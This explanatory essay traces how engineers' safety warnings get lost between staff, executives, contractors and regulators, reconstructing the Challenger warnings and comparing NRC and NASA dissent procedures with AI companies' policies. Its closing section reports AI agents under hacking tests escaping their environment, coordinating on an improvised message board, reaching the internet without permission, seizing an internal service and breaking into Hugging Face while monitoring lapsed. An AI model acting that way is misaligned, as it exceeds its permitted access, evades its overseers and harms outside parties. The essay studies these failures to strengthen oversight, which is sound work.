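# How AI safety dissent travels across firm boundaries and regulators

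## Safety dissent, the bodies it passes between, and why it may be lost

Safety dissent is a stated objection, by someone with technical knowledge, that those in charge are treating a system or decision as safer than it is. Engineers have raised such objections about spacecraft, airliners, trains and oil platforms, and more recently researchers at AI companies have raised them about the models they help to build. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter from June 2024 in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general AI models.

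The person who notices a danger can rarely remove it alone. Somebody else has to delay the launch, pay for the redesign or order the recall, so the warning has to reach them. It passes from engineer to manager to executive, and it may then cross a boundary between two bodies with separate authority, such as a company and its board or a company and its regulator. A handover occurs each time the warning passes from one person or body to the next. A gatekeeper is a person or office whose decision determines whether the warning goes further. The stopping point is the handover after which the warning no longer moved towards anyone able and willing to act on it.

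### What counts as safety dissent

Under this definition, the dissenter need not be right but must have told someone. This excludes private worry, as well as the many people who remember after an accident that they always had doubts. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist whose work on the space agency NASA comes up throughout this subject, has a much wider notion of dissent. Her 2004 paper *Theorizing disaster* uses "organisational dissent" to mean one person speaking out against authority, with examples ranging from the corporate whistleblower to the prison snitch. Safety dissent is the kind of organisational dissent in which the disagreement is about how dangerous something is.

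Safety dissent resembles several other things that often sit in the same file, including leaks and bug reports. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure, whatever its content. An employee may leak a safety objection, or may leak next year's product plans without objecting to anything. A bug report describes a fault and asks for a repair in the ordinary course of work. It becomes dissent when the reporter disputes how seriously the people in charge are taking the fault. A technician who logged damaged heat tiles after a space shuttle landed was filing the equivalent of a bug report. The engineers who pressed for satellite pictures of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, because they feared a piece of foam had damaged it, were dissenting.

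An incident report is a notice that a company sends to an authority about a harmful or dangerous event, either voluntarily or because it is required to. Because the company writes the report, readers cannot assume that it records disagreement among the staff.

Employment complaints are the hardest to separate from safety dissent, because dissent so often leads to them. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern. Once it happens, or the dissenter believes it has, there are two disputes, one about the hazard and one about the job. Sayidali and colleagues, relying on press reporting, describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the discrimination. A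 tribunal could resolve the dispute over her dismissal without determining whether the product was dangerous.

Dissent also need not allege that anyone broke a law. The signatories of the 2024 letter feared things that no statute yet prohibited. But a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish an employee, has usually meant a report of law-breaking. Sayidali and colleagues therefore favour a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, which would cover a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security whether or not the danger was illegal.

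### The bodies and what they can do

The table lists the bodies in the order a concern may reach them, though many concerns skip a step or go straight to the last body. Each body's powers depend on contracts, company charters and statutes, so the entries describe what is typical.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Test results, logs and anomalies at first hand, often for one component only | Very little; some can pause their own work or withhold a signature |
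| Executives | Summaries from every team, together with schedules, costs and contracts | Delay or cancel a release, move money and people, dismiss staff |
| Partner firm (a company that builds, distributes, hosts or buys another's system under contract) | What the contract entitles it to, and how the system behaves in its own hands | Refuse delivery or suspend its own part; it cannot direct the other company's staff |
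| Board | What executives put before it, and whatever it thinks to ask for | Replace the chief executive, block major decisions, commission an inquiry |
| Independent evaluator (an outside body that tests a developer's models or investigates its incidents) | The models and records that the developer opens to it, for as long as the developer agrees | Normally nothing; it can advise, and publish where its agreement allows |
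| Agency | Compulsory filings, the results of its own inspections, and what informants bring | Whatever its statute allows, from a request for documents to a fine or a halt to operations |
| Legislature | Testimony, documents it requests or subpoenas, press reports | Compel witnesses, change laws and budgets; it seldom stops one product directly |

From the top of the table to the bottom, people have more authority to give orders but see less for themselves and depend more on other people's descriptions. Vaughan's chapter in a NASA history volume, *NASA Cultures* (2006), traces this dependence through the shuttle programme. Top administrators and regulators relied on project groups for engineering information and analysis. NASA's internal safety staff drew their authority and funding from the organisation they were checking, and could not run tests that might contradict a project's own assessment.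 An external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Safety personnel did not hear of a problem unless the engineers themselves had classified it as serious.

An independent evaluator of AI models is in a similar position to that panel, with the added difficulty that the developer usually decides what it may examine. A regulator can also be in this position under delegated certification, which lets a company's own employees make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. The regulator then receives their conclusions when it might have inspected the hardware itself.

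When firms work as partners, the boundary between them can run through a single workplace. Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform, operated by Occidental Petroleum, that exploded in July 1988 and killed 167 people. According to Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, only 37 of the 223 crew worked for Occidental, and contractors employed the rest. Tombs wrote before the public inquiry reported and took many of his details from newspapers. A body with legal powers can also receive a warning and not pass it on. Tombs records that the Department of Energy had investigated a 1984 explosion on the same platform and kept its report secret, even when thirteen trade unions asked for it after the disaster.

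### Three accounts of loss

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint or proposal, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and so gives voice a chance. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and they would have been the most effective at complaining. Those who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War and whose colleagues gave them a recognised role as the house critic. Once their objections became predictable, colleagues could discount them.

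Applied to safety, Hirschman's scheme is a theory about what people risk by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The scheme helps explain why an engineer speaks, leaves or gives up. But it has no account of the listener, so it is much less useful for explaining how a manager can hear a warning and, by passing it on in good faith, cause it to be lost.

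The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into past disasters. His first published study compared the coal-tip slide at Aberfan, the rail crossing collision at Hixon and the Summerland leisure centre fire. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that such events have an incubation period, often of years, in which facts that conflict with accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood until a precipitating event exposes them. According to the retrospective *Barry Turner*, the regular features of this period include rigid institutional beliefs, attention to a decoy problem that hides a larger one, and a habit of disregarding complaints from outsiders.

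In Tombs's summary, Turner sorted the missing information into four kinds: facts nobody knew, facts people knew but did not fully appreciate, facts one person knew but no one combined with others in time, and facts that were available but did not fit existing ways of thinking. The third kind matters most for warnings that cross boundaries. On Piper Alpha, Occidental's press office acknowledged that workers had told a foreman on board about gas leaks but said the reports had not reached the company onshore.

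Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, builds on Turner and adds two mechanisms. One is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept, step by step, results that its own design rules do not allow. Engineers analyse an anomaly, find a margin of safety and fly again, and that decision becomes the precedent for accepting the next anomaly. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the signals seldom look alarming to the people receiving them. They may be mixed, when a bad flight is followed by several good ones; weak, when the circumstances seem unlikely to recur; or routine, when the same damage turns up every time and so seems to confirm that the engineers understand it. NASA classed foam damage to the shuttle's heat tiles as a maintenance matter from the first flight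 in 1981 until foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for information lost through the way work is divided and reported, without anyone meaning to hide it. At NASA, project teams sent their conclusions up through a four-tier review before each launch. By the time an anomaly entered that review, the team had already reinterpreted it as acceptable, and Vaughan finds that the team passed this diagnosis up the hierarchy. Senior managers therefore received an accurate account of the engineers' mistaken conclusion.

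Anyone searching the record for dissent will find memos from worried engineers before Challenger, but none about the foam problem from the years before Columbia. That problem had been normalised so early that no engineers were worried about it, so even the best-designed reporting channel would have had no objection to carry.

### Suppressed or lost

These accounts leave open whether people mostly suppress warnings or organisations mostly lose them. Vaughan calls the case she studied a mistake, not misconduct. Robert Allinson, a philosopher who reviewed her book, thinks the word "mistake" hides responsibility. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), he quotes her statement that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system" and asks how a purposeful act can also be part of banal office routine. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the people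 who set budgets and staffing than to the engineers and project managers whose reasoning Vaughan reconstructs.

Tombs makes a related criticism of Turner, whose scheme includes information that was "wilfully withheld" and information from a mistrusted source only as subcategories. Tombs argues that on Piper Alpha the mistrusted sources were workers and their unions. The two union representatives on the platform's safety committee had resigned in 1983 because they thought the committee was useless. If managers decide in advance whose knowledge counts, a warning can fail even if nobody orders workers to keep quiet. Turner had seen some of this himself, and wrote that powerful groups get to specify which hazards they recognise.

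The dispute matters because it affects which remedies would work. If gatekeepers suppress warnings, penalties for them and legal protection for dissenters should help. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that deterrence fails where people have come to see the deviant choice as normal, because they don't weigh the penalty for an act that seems proper. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likewise warned that replacing or retraining individuals creates a false belief that the underlying problem is gone. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and largely wrote one chapter of its report, so its warning is not independent support for her argument.

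The most direct way to tell suppression from structural loss in a given case is to establish what the manager passing on the report knew, and when. A dated message showing that the manager understood an objection and then cut it from the report to the next level points to suppression. If the manager only received a summary that already omitted the objection, structure is the better explanation, at least for that handover.

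Another test is whether the gatekeeper broke the rules of the time. Vaughan began her research expecting misconduct. She describes choosing the three most controversial rule violations identified by the official Challenger inquiry and checking them against NASA's own procedures. In the thirteenth month she found that the supposed violations complied with the rules, and she threw out her hypothesis. Her check was unusually good practice, and it counts against secret rule-breaking. But it does not show that a manager who was free to stay silent had no choice, and it leaves open whether the people who wrote the rules were also responsible. Allinson calls the defence from rule-following "grotesque" where lives are at stake.

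Comparing cases within one organisation helps more. NASA halted flights for problems it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, in the same years that it flew with foam damage. Managers determined to suppress all bad news would not have done that. The contrast fits Vaughan's view that ambiguous anomalies were the ones that got lost, but it also fits the harsher reading that managers gave way only when the danger was undeniable.

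Vaughan found much the same flaws behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which were seventeen years apart, so the flaws are hard to blame on a few bad managers. But despite the reforms the first inquiry had urged, the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The recurrence is therefore a better defence of the middle managers than of whoever left that funding arrangement in place.

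An instruction not to write a concern down, an altered record, or a contract that makes money conditional on silence is strong evidence of intent to suppress dissent. The agreement that Kokotajlo refused was such a contract, and it can be explained without a theory of information flow. But it applied to departing employees, so we can learn little from it about how managers treated objections from those who stayed.

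None of this gives a reliable figure for how often each thing happens. In a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out that investigations examine only the systems that failed and ignore those with the same characteristics that did not. Warnings that people heeded or successfully buried rarely lead to an inquiry. Even in a single case, what researchers can learn depends on their access to records. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews because a presidential commission had the power to demand them. The equivalent record for an AI company sits mostly in private messages and internal documents. Until the company, a court or an investigator with legal powers releases it, outsiders may be able to establish where a warning stopped but not why.

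## How to reconstruct the path of a warning: the Challenger launch decision

To reconstruct the path of a warning, an investigator has to find out who had it on each date and what each person did with it. The Challenger launch decision is a good case to study because the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, questioned the main participants under oath and published much of their testimony. Its findings are in the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

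NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986 after a freezing night. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the booster motors, had recommended against launching in such cold. They told managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, but the officials who decided on the launch never heard about the recommendation.

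### The procedure

A researcher starts with dated documents: memos, minutes, faxes, entries in fault-tracking systems, and every version of any presentation given to more than one audience. The researcher keeps these separate from what people said afterwards, when they knew the outcome.

Then list every handover in date order. Include those that should have happened and didn't, such as a scheduled review at which nobody mentioned the problem. At each one, ask five questions:

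1. Was the warning sent? Look for the document itself, or for a witness other than the sender.
2. Did it arrive? A distribution list names the intended readers. A reply, or some action, is better evidence that somebody read it.
3. Did its content survive? Compare what the sender wrote with what the recipient had in hand, especially the hazard and the action requested.
4. Could the recipient act, by stopping the work or changing it?
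5. Did the recipient have to answer? If nobody has to accept or refuse a warning, it can lapse without anyone having decided anything.

The last step is to show the draft to the people who appear in it. The Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) record that the staff gave their chronology to every witness for correction, and that the chairman promised anyone who felt unfairly criticised a prompt right of reply.

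An investigator who read only the documents would have missed the most important event in this case, the teleconference on the evening before the launch. The Commission found no mention of the seal problem in several inches of readiness documents for the flight. According to the Online Ethics Center, the Commission learned of the teleconference from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who had argued against launching. It often helps to start interviews with the people who lost the argument.

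Warnings stop in five main ways, which the later cases describe in the same terms. A warning is *withheld* if someone who has it does not pass it on, and *softened* if they pass it on without the hazard, the urgency or the requested action. It is *sent to someone without authority* if the recipient can't stop or change what it warns about. It is *received and overruled* if someone with authority hears it and decides against it. It is *ended by punishment or contract* if the employer dismisses or disciplines the dissenter, or holds them to a promise of silence.

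These labels describe what happened without assuming a motive. A manager who doesn't mention a problem because he believes it is solved has still withheld the warning. A path may include several such failures, but only one is the stopping point.

### The warnings of 1985

Each booster was made of stacked segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. If the main O-ring seals too slowly, hot gas gets past it, which engineers call blow-by. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters from a January 1985 flight that had followed an exceptionally cold spell in Florida. He found blow-by at two joints, with the grease behind the main O-ring burnt black. Engineers calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) at launch, colder than on any earlier flight.

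In February Boisjoly told review boards at Marshall that he blamed the cold. He writes in *Pre-Disaster Background* that NASA managers insisted he soften this view for the higher boards. The documents partly support his account. The Rogers Commission found that an 18-page briefing for Marshall's shuttle projects office included the warning that low temperature made blow-by more likely. The version for NASA headquarters, on 21 February, was a single page that did not mention temperature. Comparing the two shows at which stage the warning was dropped, but not who cut it or why.

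Thiokol then tested the rubber by squeezing an O-ring between two plates and moving them apart at roughly the rate a joint opens in flight. At 100°F the O-ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the damage occurred within 0.6 seconds of ignition. Boisjoly writes that his engineering managers considered the result too sensitive to release, and that NASA first saw it in July, about four months after the test. Thiokol delayed the warning by withholding the result, but did not stop it.

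On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. On an April flight, the main O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and hot gas had eroded its backup. If that happened in a joint between segments, he wrote, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team to fix the seals.

The memo does well on the five questions. It reached Lund intact, and Lund had the power to set up a team, which he announced on 20 August. But Boisjoly's boss had stamped the memo "company private", so few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Commission. The team also got little support. In October its members were still complaining about purchase orders and borrowed staff, and Boisjoly never found out whether his reports went any further up. He did not mention temperature in the memo or ask anyone to stop flying,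 so it should not be read as a warning about cold launches.

On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the history of damage to the seals. The Commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the presenters advised that it was safe to keep flying under certain conditions, and their conclusions and recommendations did not mention cold.

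Other people warned colleagues who couldn't do much about the problem. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told others on the seal team that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The Los Angeles Times (1986), quoting documents obtained by the New York Times, reported that Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, wrote to his superior in July that the seals were compromising flight safety. Cook's branch worked out the shuttle programme's budget needs and did not approve launches.

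### The night before the launch

In NASA's four-tier review, contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV and Marshall's project managers were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, was at Level I. The table follows the Commission's chronology, in Eastern time.

| Time | Handover | What passed | Result |
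|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm, 27 January | A Marshall manager to Thiokol | A question: did the forecast cold worry anyone? | Thiokol's engineers met and decided that it did |
| 4:00 pm | Ebeling in Utah to McDonald at the launch site | Concern about the seals | Arrived; McDonald asked Marshall's staff for a teleconference |
| 5:45 pm | Thiokol to Marshall, first teleconference | The opinion that NASA should delay the launch | Arrived, but listeners disagreed about what they had heard |
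| 7:00 pm | Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy of Marshall to its director, William Lucas | News that Thiokol had a concern | Arrived in outline |
| 8:45 pm | Thiokol to Marshall, second teleconference | A recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F | Arrived in full; Marshall's managers disputed it |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers to four of its executives, in private | Renewed objections | Received and overruled |
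| 11:00 pm | Thiokol's executives to Marshall | A recommendation to launch, calling the cold a concern but the data inconclusive | Softened |
| 11:15 pm | McDonald to Mulloy and Reinartz | Further arguments for delay | They told him it was not his concern, but that they would pass it on as advice |
| 11:30 pm | Mulloy and Reinartz to Aldrich | News about the ships that recovered the boosters | O-ring warning withheld |
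| 5:00 am, 28 January | Mulloy and Reinartz to Lucas | News that Thiokol's concern had been resolved | Softened, and sent to someone outside the launch chain |
| 9:00 am | Meeting of the launch managers | Discussion of ice on the pad | Nobody raised the O-rings |

The disagreement about the first teleconference shows why an investigator should ask every recipient what they understood. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard Thiokol recommending a delay, while Reinartz heard questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised him to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he himself had decided not to.

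At the second teleconference Lund presented the 53°F limit, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto. Thiokol's programme manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes off the line, and the company took about thirty.

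Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, called for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. In his account on the Online Ethics Center website, Boisjoly says Mason had first asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts, in which someone pointed out that O-rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them. Lund conceded that the usual roles had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that a motor was ready, but that evening its managers had been trying to prove that it would fail. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy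 denied telling them to reconsider.

When the line reopened, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's managers could not have heard the argument in Utah because the microphones were off, but McDonald was in the room with them. He refused to sign the launch recommendation, so Kilminster, his supervisor, signed it and faxed it. Mulloy testified that he had not known of any request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster always signed such papers. Either way, McDonald's refusal did not block the recommendation, since someone else could sign it, and nobody could tell from the fax that he had refused. Mulloy and Hardy recalled that McDonald's one remark on the open line had been about the backup O-ring, and Hardy had taken it as support for launching.

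The warning stopped short of the launch officials at a phone call made after the private caucus. McDonald was still pressing the objection when the caucus was over, and within half an hour the two men he was pressing were on the phone to Aldrich, who could have stopped the launch. They told him about the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings.

Aldrich might not have stopped the launch even if Thiokol's original recommendation had reached him. The Commission thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known everything, and the launch director testified that he would have waited for 53°F, but hindsight may have influenced both judgments. Aldrich did receive a second warning, from Rockwell, which built the orbiter and was worried about ice on the pad. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company considered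 the launch unsafe. At the 9:00 am meeting, they said that Rockwell could not assure safety. Aldrich understood this as a small additional risk and went ahead. The Commission found the message ambiguous but still thought the decision questionable. Thiokol's original recommendation would probably have been more effective because it specified a minimum temperature, which would have been harder to misread.

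### Whether the engineers presented their data badly

Edward Tufte, who writes about the graphic display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. None of the 13 charts prepared for the decision showed O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte thought a single scatterplot would have done so, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) sets out his argument to rebut it.

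The statistics support him. According to the Rogers Commission, three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or above had heat damage to the seals, while all four flights at 63°F or below had it. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. On the night, managers had compared only the damaged flights, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so the comparison hid the effect of temperature.

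Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data for Tufte's plot. The engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two of the earlier launches. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, as part of a longer list, and received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because on the cold flight of January 1985 the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the O-rings were still at 53°F. Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte scored the wrong thing. His scale added up all kinds of damage, but the engineers feared that a cold O-ring would not seal at all, and the best evidence of that was how much gas had blown past the O-rings.

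Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, and it assigns one serious burn-through to the wrong flight. Still, its argument about what the engineers could have drawn that evening is stronger than Tufte's. Tufte's criticism applies more to the two organisations, NASA and Thiokol, than to the people in the room. The Commission published a joint temperature for every flight within months of the accident, and it faulted both organisations for never having done the analysis. Boisjoly's request for data was itself a handover, and it failed because nobody was required to answer it.

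I also doubt that the chart would have settled the matter.

By Lund's account, Marshall's managers were asking for proof that the joint would fail, but a scatterplot could only have shown that the risk was higher.

### Whether the managers broke the rules

Mulloy argued that he had no duty to tell Aldrich. No launch criterion covered joint temperature, so Thiokol's advice did not involve a violation that required a waiver. The booster project had dealt with the issue at Level III, where it settled many problems that Aldrich never heard about. Vaughan checked the most controversial supposed violations against NASA's own procedures and found that NASA had complied, which supports this kind of defence. Even the Commission accepted that NASA had followed the review process in a procedural sense.

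Aldrich disagreed, testifying that the programme did require critical problems to go to Level II and through him to Level I. He could only conclude that Marshall's managers had not thought this problem significant enough. Both men may be right, because the rule applied only to critical problems, and the managers who had to follow it decided which problems were critical. Under such a rule, a manager who misjudges a hazard can comply fully without passing on the warning.

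The Commission had a firmer case about the launch constraint that Mulloy placed on the shuttle after the nozzle damage of April 1985. A launch constraint was a formal hold that someone had to resolve or waive before each flight. Mulloy waived it for the six flights before Challenger, and he testified that he waived it for Challenger too. NASA's written rules required such constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one. Mulloy answered that he had imposed it himself to make sure each readiness review dealt with the problem, but the Commission found neither the constraint nor its waivers in any readiness briefing. The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, not the type of joint that failed on Challenger, so reporting it would have alerted senior officials to the seal problem but not to the effect of cold.

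### The arithmetic of handovers

A warning can fail to arrive even when each person along the way is fairly reliable. Suppose it needs five handovers, and each person passes it on with probability 0.8. It then arrives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding a second, independent route of the same kind raises this to about 55%, because the probability that both routes fail is 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45. The 0.8 is illustrative, as nobody has measured such a rate.

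The improvement depends on the routes failing for unrelated reasons. If whatever blocks one always blocks the other, the second route adds nothing and the figure stays at 33%. If the routes merge at a single gatekeeper who passes on 30% of warnings, no more than 30% can get through, however many routes there are.

Aldrich could have learned about the seals through several routes besides the teleconference, but these were far from independent. Projects had to log flight anomalies and send them to his office, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The readiness reviews relied on the same project's view that the erosion was acceptable. Marshall's problem-tracking system should have prompted a quality representative to raise the open constraint before the flight. But in December 1985, Thiokol asked to close the seal problem because Marshall's engineering director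 wanted old items off the list. Mulloy said he rejected the request, but on 23 January, five days before the launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

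## From technical staff to executives

Roger Boisjoly never found out whether his reports on the shuttle's seals went beyond his own managers. A formal dissent procedure is meant to prevent that by specifying who must answer an objection, by what date, and to whom the dissenter can appeal if it is rejected. Most of the internal channels that AI companies have described publicly let employees report misconduct with a promise of protection, but don't require anyone to decide whether an employee is right about a danger.

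### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, lets employees and contractors file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. They use a separate process, called non-concurrence, to object to a position still in draft, according to the NRC's overview of the two programmes.

Under the NRC's directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023), staff should first talk to their supervisor, and the agency expects this to settle most disagreements. If it doesn't, the employee files a form and a programme manager helps assign the case to the head of an office or region. The head consults the dissenter and sets up a panel of employees who know the subject. After the panel reports, the head makes a decision, and the dissenter receives it with the reasons.

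The agency aims to do all this within 135 business days, and the office head needs the enforcement director's approval to take longer. A dissenter who loses can appeal to the executive director or, if the office reports directly to the commissioners, to the Commission itself. The agency aims to complete appeals within 77 business days, so a dissenter who appeals may wait 212 business days, about ten months, even if both stages finish on time.

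Under the procedure, the office head sets completion dates for any follow-up work and must tell the dissenter the reason for any delay and the new date. A manager can stand in for a dissenter who doesn't want a visible role. A contractor whose budget doesn't cover the time needed to write up an objection can ask the agency for more money. Using the procedure does not affect anyone's right to go to the inspector general or to Congress.

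The process also has weaknesses. The person who decides may run the office whose position is in dispute, so a dissenter may not get an independent decision-maker until the appeal. The NRC forbids reprisals, but it revised the directive partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisal and its chilling effect on staff, so the ban had evidently not solved the problem.

The procedure is also slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for 10 days with one generator out of service. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the NRC agreed, and agency staff filed a formal objection. The agency's current goal is to decide on an objection in 27 weeks, but a 62-day permission runs out in about nine. Senior managers are supposed to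 act sooner if an objection looks immediately important for public safety, but one of them has to recognise that it is.

### NASA's procedure

After the Columbia accident, NASA added a dissenting-opinion process to its rules for managing space-flight programmes. Someone who disagrees with a decision can go along with it, support it but record their disagreement, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint paper setting out the agreed facts and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management and simultaneously notify the level above that. If the matter is urgent, they can argue it in person and do the paperwork afterwards. Management gives the dissenter a documented decision, which also goes into the project's records. The dissenter can appeal as far up as the NASA Administrator. The rules call for a timely review but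 set no deadline.

The notice to the second level up is probably the most valuable part. If a rule like this had covered Thiokol's engineers, Arnold Aldrich would have heard about their objection to launching Challenger whether or not Stanley Reinartz thought it important. The joint paper also helps, because it is hard to soften an objection when the objector has to approve the wording.

Both procedures are for people who already disagree and are willing to sign an objection, or at least have a stand-in sign it, so neither would have caught the shuttle's foam problem.

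### What AI companies have published

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024, after criticism of the agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. As of mid-2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not published theirs. Under OpenAI's policy, staff can take a concern to a manager, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline. The company promises not to retaliate against them and acknowledges their right to contact government agencies.

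Anthropic described a narrower channel in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about that officer. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which directs them to managers, human resources or an ethics helpline and forbids retaliation. California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel, so we can no longer infer much about a company from the fact that it has one.

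Anthropic's channel has a named owner and a way to bypass that owner, the two features most often missing. But all three documents are mainly designed for reports that somebody has broken a rule. An engineer who thinks the rule is too weak, or that a test no rule covers is dangerous, isn't reporting a breach. None of the three documents provides for the technical panel, reasoned decision by a target date, and appeal on the merits that the NRC offers such a person.

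An AI company could fairly object that the NRC's 27-week review is useless for a model test that lasts days. The objection is much weaker against NASA's version, which two engineers and two managers could finish in an afternoon.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. The employees were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

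凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a detailed Chinese retelling of the story, includes OpenAI's reply and more of what staff told the newspaper. The two employees said the company took no extra safety measures after their emails, and that staff had been raising similar concerns for months but the company ignored them or acted too slowly each time. According to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved, though this doesn't establish who answered the emails.

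OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it needed to improve its security practices faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

The executives received the warning and answered it, so the headline's word "ignored" isn't quite right, but they apparently didn't say whether the monitoring was adequate. The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the word of the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name. A fuller judgement would need the emails themselves, with their dates, the names of the recipients and the exact measures the employees asked for.

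Staff had made broadly similar complaints before. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security practices with top leaders even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Those concerns, however, were about outsiders getting hold of OpenAI's secrets rather than models getting out of a test.

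OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, lets readers compare the emails with what other people at the company noticed. The table follows OpenAI's chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The chronology gives no follow-up |
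| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and opened a security incident |
| 5–6 July | Leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered | Staff repaired and restricted the service |
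| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI connected the tests with the break-in at Hugging Face | The tests continued |
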